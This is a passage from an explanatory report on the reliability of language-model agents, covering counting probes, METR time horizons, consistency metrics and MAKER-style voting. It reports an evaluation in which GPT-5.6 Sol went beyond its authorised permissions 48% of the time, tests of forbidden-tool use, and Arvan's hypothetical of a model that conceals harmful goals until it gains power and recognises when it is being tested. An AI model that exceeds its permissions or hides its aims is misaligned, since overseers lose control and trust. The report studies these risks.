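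Accuracy collapsed when models received two actions per turn, because they had to work out the state after the first action without writing it down. Letting them reason in writing first restored much of the accuracy.

Written notes only help if the model can match each note to a place in the task. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, prevented this by asking models to count identical items, such as a row of a's separated by commas, without tools. A note such as "40 so far" is of little use when the fortieth item looks the same as its neighbours. Dai and Fan defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more than half the time.

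Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 96. Newer models had a median capacity only 1.6 times that of the oldest ones, although the amount of text a model can take in had grown about 80 times. Accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a certain length, then fell abruptly. Some models' wrong answers were often exactly 100 too low. In the 77 models with optional reasoning, turning it on used a median of 224 times as many tokens but left the median capacity unchanged.

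Reasoning helped much more on tasks where a model can write down a running value and find it again. Three models followed chains of references and streams of updates at lengths up to several times their counting capacity. In another test, where models tracked four objects as they swapped places, reasoning raised the number of swaps they could follow in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6.

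Dai and Fan also found that models carry some state forward internally. They replaced the internal values for the last few items in one sequence with values from a sequence of a different length. In 10 of 13 cases, gpt-oss-20b then continued counting from the other sequence's total. The same kind of replacement shifted Gemma 4 26B's answers about the moving objects. But when that model could reason before answering, it reread the text and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases. Written reasoning can correct a faulty internal state if the text contains enough information to rebuild the right one.

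It is uncertain how closely a model's ability to count relates to its performance on real work. The first version of Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* concluded that current models cannot stably execute even simple rules. The revised version presents the link between counting and long tasks as a hypothesis. Its best evidence is that models with higher counting capacity also have longer METR time horizons, even after controlling for general ability. The correlation of 0.74 remained statistically significant after a correction for searching 66 benchmarks, but it is based on only 24 models.

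Unlike counting, the MD5 calculation in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* gives every intermediate value a name and puts it in the context. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had to carry four large numbers exactly through all 196 tool calls. On the better of two hosting services, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those answers were correct. Another 71 runs there never produced an answer, although some of these were development runs that the researchers stopped early. A fairly small model can therefore keep exact state over a long procedure, but 21 correct answers in 105 runs are not enough to conclude that it does so dependably.

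Success also depended on the harness returning the model's earlier reasoning to it on every turn. When the researchers moved the same text into the model's visible replies, runs usually failed within the first 24 calls. In some longer runs, the model lost its place in the procedure. In seven of these, it skipped from round 39 of 64 to round 48, and none of the seven produced the right answer.

### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

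Much of the public argument about these failures began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apple researchers. It tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which n disks need at least 2^n − 1 moves. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero on every puzzle. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a basic limit on reasoning, but Raju and Netrapalli dispute that conclusion.

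Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by Claude Opus. One objection, that the scoring penalized models for failing to solve impossible cases of the River Crossing puzzle, was clearly right. In that puzzle, six or more pairs of people cannot get across in a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism.

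The objection about output length is weaker. Lawsen first argued that the models reached their output limit, then corrected the calculation. At about ten tokens per move, the limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 disks, but most models failed before nine. In the corrected version, Lawsen argues that models deliberately cut long answers short, and cites one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

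Another possible explanation was that the models lost track of the disks. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, tested this by having software keep track of the position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 moved one disk at a time through a tool call, and the software blocked illegal moves and returned the new position after each call. Performance collapsed with fewer disks than it did when the models wrote out the whole solution at once. The models got stuck in loops. With eight disks, when they came back to a position, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time.

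The software recorded where the disks were, but not how far the model had got in a plan for moving them. One simple plan is to move the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction, and to make the only other legal move in between. Without such a plan, a model can be given the exact position of every disk and still not find the next move. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, on two models that developers have since replaced, so their finding that models did worse when playing step by step may not hold generally. Other researchers have since used voting on each step to get models through a million-step Hanoi puzzle without an error.

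### Programs that models write for themselves

In the circuit test and in Lawsen's version of Hanoi, the model succeeded once it wrote a program to do the exact work. Both sides of the argument about external control can use this result. Supporters can point out that two leading models, reasoning at high effort, could not do in text what a short program does easily. Asking a model to keep a long exact calculation in its context is therefore a poor design if it could run code instead.

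Sceptics can answer that the harness supplied only a general way to run code, and the models wrote the solutions themselves. More capable models also needed less help. At depth 127, Qwen3 30B often solved the circuit with a single program, while the 4B model needed several rounds of running and correcting its code. At depth 31, running code increased token use only modestly, by about 35% at most, and the 30B model often used fewer tokens with code than without it.

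But a program that an agent writes for itself only calculates; it does not control what the agent does. Suppose the refund agent writes a query that adds up all earlier refunds on an order. If the query is correct, the total will be exact, however long the case history is. Yet the agent can still pay without running the query, or run it on the wrong order. To prevent the payment in those cases, developers must build a record of refunds into the payment process, where the agent cannot skip it.

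## What better models have gained in reliability, and what testing can prove

If a refund agent always checked for earlier refunds, a shop would not need software to force the check. People who expect models to become this dependable can point to years of steady improvement. The best-known measure of it comes from METR.

### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is the time human experts typically need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent takes. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

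METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from a second of human work to more than 20 hours. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the time t that a person needs:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

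GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of under four minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached five hours and 20 minutes by the end of that year. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days. The doubling time has shortened to 131 days among models released since 2023 and 89 days among those released since 2024.

In 2026, models began to exceed what METR's tasks could reliably measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with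 this set of tasks.

In November 2026, METR published new results on much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful.

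The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Some doublings also represent a larger gain than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for models than tasks taking two minutes. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours.

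### From half the time to nearly always

No shop would accept an agent that gets half its refunds right. To find the horizon at a higher success rate p, METR solves the same curve for t:

H_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the bracket equals 1/4. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's first figures for GPT-5 as two hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The task length is thus 5.5 times shorter at 80% than at 50%, which implies a β of about 0.81. The formula then gives about nine minutes at 90% and 30 seconds at 99%.

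METR does not publish 99% horizons. It explains that measuring them would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them. A few broken tasks or a different method could also change the result considerably.

METR's analysis of Opus 4.6 shows how fragile such a figure would be. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and these failures flatten the whole curve. When the analyst counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had only improved. Extending the original curve to 99% gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of roughly 20 seconds, shorter than that of GPT-5, a much weaker model. At that level, the estimate mostly reflects a handful of odd failures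 on easy tasks.

Still, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at much the same rate as those at lower ones, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. For GPT-5, the gap between the 50% and 99% horizons is about eight doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model about two and a half years after GPT-5 could do with 99% reliability what GPT-5 did half the time. Anyone who accepts this projection has good reason not to build elaborate controls for tasks that models can already do fairly well. The projection's weakness is that failures on easy tasks may not disappear at the same rate.

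A 50% horizon also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a shop can tell in advance which cases belong to the first third, it can give those to the agent and the rest to people.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and software can score them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the horizons that Naam infers from the trend are 33 times longer than those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam derived the METR side of the comparison from a general index of model capability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But other tests of demanding work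 point the same way:

- Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for employees.
- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 technical tasks. The best, GPT-6 Astra, fully or almost fully completed 48% of them.

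### 840 runs without a forbidden action

Recent models can be very dependable on simple procedures. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, on 14 routine jobs such as coding invoices, processing refunds and approving purchases. In each job, the goal was to bring a queue of items to 100% completion, but the rules required the agent to set one item aside, so a correct run ended between 80% and 90%. The agent also had a tool that would complete the blocked item, but the rules forbade using it. In some runs, a status message said that using the tool would count towards the goal.

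In all 840 runs, the agents followed the rules and never used the forbidden tool, although the software did not block it. A typical run took 16 tool calls. If the agents had been 99% accurate on each call, about 125 runs would have gone wrong, according to the compounding formula. The setting for how much the model reasons before acting made no difference to the results, and the low setting used about 43% fewer output tokens than the highest.

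This is some of the best evidence that a model can follow a written procedure without a gate, but the jobs were short and all their rules were in the prompt. The temptation was also weaker than the total suggests, because only 30 runs still had the blocked item open when the agent learned that the tool would count. In the others, the agent had already set the item aside or never received the message.

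The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much worse on a harder test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that gives agents difficult or impossible tasks, which may tempt them to exceed their permissions. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement from one generation to the next, but nobody could have predicted Sol's behaviour here from its clean record in the office.

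### Reliability beside accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether reliability improves along with accuracy. They divided their four questions about reliability into twelve metrics and applied them to 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo in early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail in 20% of cases.

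| Dimension | Metrics | What changed in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome in repeated runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost | Little |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail; when formats and tool names change; when the user rewords the request | Modest gains on rewording; most models already did well on the other two |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches the success rate; confidence is higher for successes than for failures; a Brier score that combines both | Confidence matches success better; telling successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
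| Safety | Share of runs that break no rule; severity of the violations | Far fewer violations |

Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into an overall score. Over 24 months, that score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. They leave safety out of the average so that many harmless runs cannot hide a rare disaster. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds, the failures a shop most wants to avoid.

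The consistency metric itself may partly explain the slow progress. An agent scores lowest when it succeeds half the time, so a model that used to fail almost always and now succeeds in about half its attempts gets a lower consistency score, even though it is more useful. Part of the flat trend on GAIA could come from models passing through this middle range.

Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true of a model that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from that. Of two agents with 90% accuracy, one may always fail on the same tenth of tasks, while the other fails unpredictably. Developers can study the first agent's failures and avoid giving it those tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a large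 model has more ways to approach a task.

The study used one harness for each test and a language model to judge safety. The newest models it covers are from mid-2026, and more recent results show faster gains.

### Succeeding every time

Another way to measure consistency is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. The makers of τ-bench introduced it as a counterpart to pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. If a model succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

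pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With five successes in six runs, pass@4 is 100%, because any four runs include a success. But pass^4 is only 5/15, or 33%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this to questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family need the same skill and differ only in details such as names, order or layout. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 current models, without tools. The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

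| Model | One try | Same question, 4 of 4 | Whole family, 16 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on whole families. Small differences on a single try become large when every answer has to be right. For example, Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column but 29 points behind in the last.

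If each answer had been independent of the others, with the model's single-try rate as its chance of being correct, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored 70% on whole families and Opus 5.5 23%. Both did much better because each model tends to fail the same questions repeatedly. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

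The clusters are surprisingly small. In most families where a leading model failed, it failed on only one of the four versions of the question and got the other three right in every run. Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models got one version wrong, but the other three versions caused few errors, so a tester who tried only those three would have had little warning of the failure.

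The scores probably understate how well these models do on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters little for a refund based on database records. On text questions, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on whole families. The smallest models made 111 of the 132 errors in carrying out simple text procedures.

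Newer models are also more consistent. On whole families, Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra. More reasoning helped too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at its highest setting, so Xu and Wu's finding that low effort is enough for routine office work does not extend to all easy tasks.

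People are not perfectly reliable on such questions either. Kelly and colleagues gave one question from each family to four people, who answered 90.8% correctly, even though the researchers had already removed questions that fewer than three of the four could answer.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose an agent completes n test runs without a failure. Its true failure rate q could still be above zero, and a simple calculation shows how far. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

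(1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996). Xu and Wu calculate the exact upper bound for each of their groups of runs. With no failures, it is 3.5% for 84 runs and 5.2% for 56. Pooling all 840 runs would lower it to about 0.36%, or one run in 280. For the 30 runs with the strongest temptation, the bound is 9.5%.

To support a claim of at most one failure in 100,000 refunds, a shop would need about 300,000 clean runs. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000. An agent that only just meets the standard, failing once in 100,000 runs on average, has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 without a failure, while one that fails once in a million has a 74% chance. An agent must therefore fail several times less often than the claimed rate for testers to have a good chance of confirming the claim.

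The amount of testing needed depends on whether the claim counts steps or whole tasks. For a task of 1,000 steps, 99% success requires an error rate of about one in 100,000 steps, but 300 runs of the whole task without an error are enough to show it, because they contain 300,000 steps.

Running this many tests need not take long if many run at once. The faster model in Xu and Wu's study took 37 seconds for a typical run at low effort. At that speed, 300,000 runs would take about 130 days one after another, or little more than a day with 100 running at once.

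The calculation assumes that runs are independent and resemble real use, which is harder to satisfy. Repeating the same few cases thousands of times can't replace testing varied ones, because a model can answer three versions of a question perfectly and keep failing the fourth, as *Humanity's First Exam* shows. Xu and Wu's 840 runs cover only 14 jobs. If those jobs were a random sample of office work, finding no failures in any of them would not rule out that the agent fails regularly on up to 19% of other jobs.

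Real refunds would give a more representative sample than invented ones, but they arrive slowly. A shop with 1,000 refunds a day would need 300 days to collect 300,000, and by then it would probably be using another model. Xu and Wu tested GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and by November Kelly and colleagues were testing GPT-6.2. Earlier results are still useful evidence about a new version, but the bound applies only to the agent tested. Changing the prompt or the tools can matter as much as changing the model.

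### Whether any test can establish future behaviour

In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that even a huge number of tests would not be enough, because a model can meet a practically infinite range of situations and researchers can test only a tiny part of it. They cannot safely test some of the most important situations, such as one in which a model really controls critical infrastructure.

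Arvan then compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth, and the other is to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at a certain date, and then to lie. Both rules produce the same behaviour until that date, so no test can tell them apart. Arvan argues that studying the model's internal workings does not help, because that evidence also comes from a limited set of situations. Arvan adds that a model with harmful goals would have a reason to hide them, and that models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

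The 3/n bound applies to later cases only if the tested sample resembles them. It does not depend on how many situations are possible, just as a pollster does not need a larger sample for a larger country. Arvan's second rule is a problem because the change happens under conditions that no earlier sample could include.

But the same argument applies to people. A bookkeeper's 20-year record of honesty fits both an honest person and one who is honest until a large enough sum comes within reach. The argument also applies to every other prediction from experience. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with the invented colour "grue", which describes things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". People still expect the next emerald to be green, and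 rightly, because two hypotheses can fit the same data without being equally likely. If Arvan's argument ruled out trust in models, it would also rule out trust in bookkeepers, bridges and medicines.

The reply weakens the conclusion that testing gives only an illusion of safety. Tests can show that a given failure rate is unlikely without ruling it out, and most decisions need no more than that. But models differ from people in ways that make the prediction less secure. Employers know from long experience how honest people tend to be under pressure, and a bookkeeper has a reputation and a job to lose. Experience with any one model covers months at most, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how much its conduct can change with the situation. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so an unexpected situation could cause the same failure in thousands of shops at once.

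Arvan proposes treating AI as societies treat people, with policing and practices that encourage good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. For example, a shop may trust its bookkeeper and still require a second signature on large payments, because the signature works whether or not the trust is justified. Similarly, a gate against double payment works whichever rule the model has learned.

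## Repeating each step and taking a vote

A second signature on a large payment helps because two people are less likely to both make a mistake than one person is to make it alone. Engineers use the same idea, called redundancy, to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Some aircraft and satellites have three computers do the same calculation and follow the answer that at least two of them give. If each computer is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, two or more are wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

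A harness can easily add redundancy to a language model's work by asking the same question several times. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used this method to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier models had failed the same puzzle with fewer than ten disks.

### One move per call

The MAKER system asks the model for one move at a time. Each call contains the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with its move and the new position. The harness passes these on to the next call and drops the rest of the reply, so old reasoning cannot mislead the model in later calls.

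The harness repeats each call until one answer has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, the first three replies settle a step if they are identical. If one of them is wrong, the right answer needs two more votes. The harness also discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format and repeats the call.

To see how much this helps, let p be the chance that a single reply is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong replies agree with each other. Take any sequence of replies that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping right and wrong replies gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. That sequence contains k more wrong replies and k fewer right ones, so it is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. The factor is the same for every such pair of sequences, so the chance that the vote picks the right answer is

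P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and the chance of getting all s steps right is

P(task) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

For the 20-disk puzzle and a step accuracy of 99%, this gives:

| Required lead k | Chance that the vote is wrong | Success over 1,048,575 steps | Average replies per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
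| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 5.1 |

Raising k by one divides the error rate by 99, so a task can be 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. A less accurate model needs a larger lead, but still a practical one. At 90% accuracy, k = 9 is enough for a 99% chance of completing the million steps. For the seven-step refund, k = 2 would raise the success rate from 93% to 99.93% and require about two replies per step.

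These costs stay low only if each call covers few moves. Two replies count as votes for the same answer only if they match exactly. If a call covers 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, about one reply in 23,000 gets them all right, and the wrong replies have errors in so many different places that they rarely match each other. The harness has to repeat the call until it gets several perfect replies. With m moves per call, the expected cost rises in proportion to 1/p^(m − 1). At 99% accuracy and the same k, using 100 moves per call costs 2.7 times as much as using one, and using 1,000 costs about 23,000 times as much. Meyerson and colleagues assume that a call's cost is proportional to the number of moves in it. In practice, every call also has to repeat the instructions, so grouping a few moves per call could be cheaper than making a separate call for each.

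### The 20-disk run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often different models got single moves wrong, then calculated how much each model would cost for a 95% chance of success. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini was by far the cheapest of the commercial models, although o3-mini, a reasoning model, made fewer errors. They chose gpt-4.1-mini with k = 3. According to the formula, a lead of three votes is enough if fewer than about one reply in 270 is wrong, and the model's error rate on replies of normal length was around one in 1,000.

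MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most steps were settled after three rounds of voting, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after that, as the theory predicts. A weaker rule that accepts the first answer to get three votes would also have produced a perfect result.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds. Disk 13 was alone on one peg, and another peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some replies treated disk 14, which was listed first for its peg, as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that stack. These replies wrote the resulting position in two ways, so the harness counted them as separate answers, which split the votes for this mistake. The move was illegal because it put disk 13 on top of the smaller disk 2, and a few lines of code could have rejected it without a vote.

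One perfect run shows that the method can complete the task, but a single success is consistent with a true success rate as low as 5%. The votes also converged steadily, which is better evidence that the rate is high, at least for this puzzle.

### Why MAKER discards some replies

MAKER rejects replies longer than 750 tokens because long replies tend to contain confused reasoning. Replies over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one of them, the model treated disk 2 as movable even though it was underneath disk 1. It therefore listed three legal moves where the strategy guarantees exactly one, and kept rechecking the position until it reached the output limit of 2,048 tokens.

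Such replies were too rare to affect average accuracy much, but they contributed to repeated errors on the same step. If errors had been independent, the first two replies should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. They were both wrong far more often with the longer limit and a parser that repaired badly formatted replies. Discarding the suspicious replies removed some of these shared errors.

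The problem had not appeared in a smaller test. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and it never got the same step wrong both times. But by the 3/n rule, that result would be compatible with the model getting about 300 steps wrong both times in the full puzzle.

Besides checking the format, the stricter parser rejects any position that does not contain each of the disks from 1 to 20 exactly once, so a reply that omits a disk is not counted in the vote. This part of MAKER's reliability comes from a rule about the puzzle that a programmer wrote into the code.

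### The program around the model

In MAKER, an ordinary program stores the current position, builds each prompt, counts the votes, records the winning move and stops after the last step, so the model doesn't have to remember how far the task has got. Because this is external state control, the million-step result is strong evidence that a small, cheap model can carry out a long procedure inside a suitable harness, but weak evidence that a model can manage one by itself.

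MAKER's control is looser than it could be because the program copies the new position from the winning reply instead of working it out from the winning move. If a wrong position won the vote, the program would pass it on, and every later step would build on it. The program can guarantee that no position with a missing disk gets through, but the moves are only probably right, and that probability depends on the assumptions behind the formula.

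The researchers also supplied much of the solution by putting the strategy in the prompt and deciding what counted as a step. Cognizant's own account of the work, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes MAKER as executing a known plan and names planning as the next thing to attempt. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle. They chose it because every right answer is known, which makes it a good test of execution.

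In a preliminary experiment, the model divided up the work itself. In some calls it proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and in others it voted on the proposals and the solutions. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy. However, multiplication divides neatly into smaller problems, and it is unclear how many business tasks do.

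### Hard steps

Voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If 40% of replies are right and the other 60% share the same mistake, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to 2%. *DIANOIA* (2026), a study of systems that combine several model calls, likewise reports that majority voting amplifies errors on problems where accuracy is below 50%. Even when average accuracy is high, a single step where most replies share the same mistake is enough to spoil a long task.

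*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps like this in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. It has a row of squares with n red pieces on the left, n blue pieces on the right and one empty square between them. The two colours have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a piece of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the model received the strategy and made one move per call, and the first answer to lead by three votes was accepted at each step.

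On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time. With 12 pieces of each colour, voting completed the puzzle in only 16% of runs, although it has 168 moves.

Each call receives only the current position, so once a wrong position wins the vote, no later call can detect the error. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. More votes do not help on a step where the model usually makes the same mistake.

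The models made most of these mistakes when writing out the new position, not when choosing the move. In a long row of identical pieces, o4-mini tended to leave out a red one, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. These counting errors resemble those Dai and Fan found with rows of identical letters. A harness that applied the chosen move itself would avoid them, but Pushkin and Abbé excluded outside tools to study what models can do alone.

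The LEAD method gives the model a little more context when a step looks difficult. For a puzzle of size n, it first collects n single-move replies and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts moves it has already accepted. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the current step, and voting continues until one answer leads by three.

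Starting earlier helps because a step can be hard for a model only when the model starts there. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step in the 15-piece puzzle right half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

| Model | Pieces per colour | Moves | Single moves with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
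| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 60% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 solved the 14-piece puzzle every time, never solved the 15-piece puzzle, and did well again with 16 pieces. The outcome depends on whether a puzzle happens to contain a step that the model usually gets wrong, not on the puzzle's length, so success on one task is a poor guide to success on a slightly different one.

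LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution on o4-mini's 13-piece puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone. It also detects a hard step only when replies disagree. On the largest puzzles for GPT-5.2 and Qwen, 16 or 17 replies were often unanimous and wrong, so Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of replies to 70. If 95% of replies share a mistake, all 17 replies will contain it 42% of the time, while all 70 will contain it 3% of the time.

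### Errors that voters share

The formula also assumes that the replies to a step fail independently. Suppose that on one step in a million, a model gives the same wrong answer every time. A task as long as the 20-disk puzzle would then fail about 65% of the time, whatever the value of k. For a 95% chance of success, such steps would have to be rarer than one in 20 million.

Repeated answers from one model often share errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which OpenAI's gpt-4.1 answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Those questions are much harder than moving a disk, but the result shows that answers can agree because the model consistently makes the same mistake.

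Software engineers found this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students write a missile-defence program and ran each version on a million test cases. All but four of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, yet as many as eight failed on the same case. The students had worked separately but found the same parts of the task difficult.

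In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million test cases, while about 115 such cases would be expected if their errors were independent. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the errors had been independent, a group of three would have failed less than once on average.

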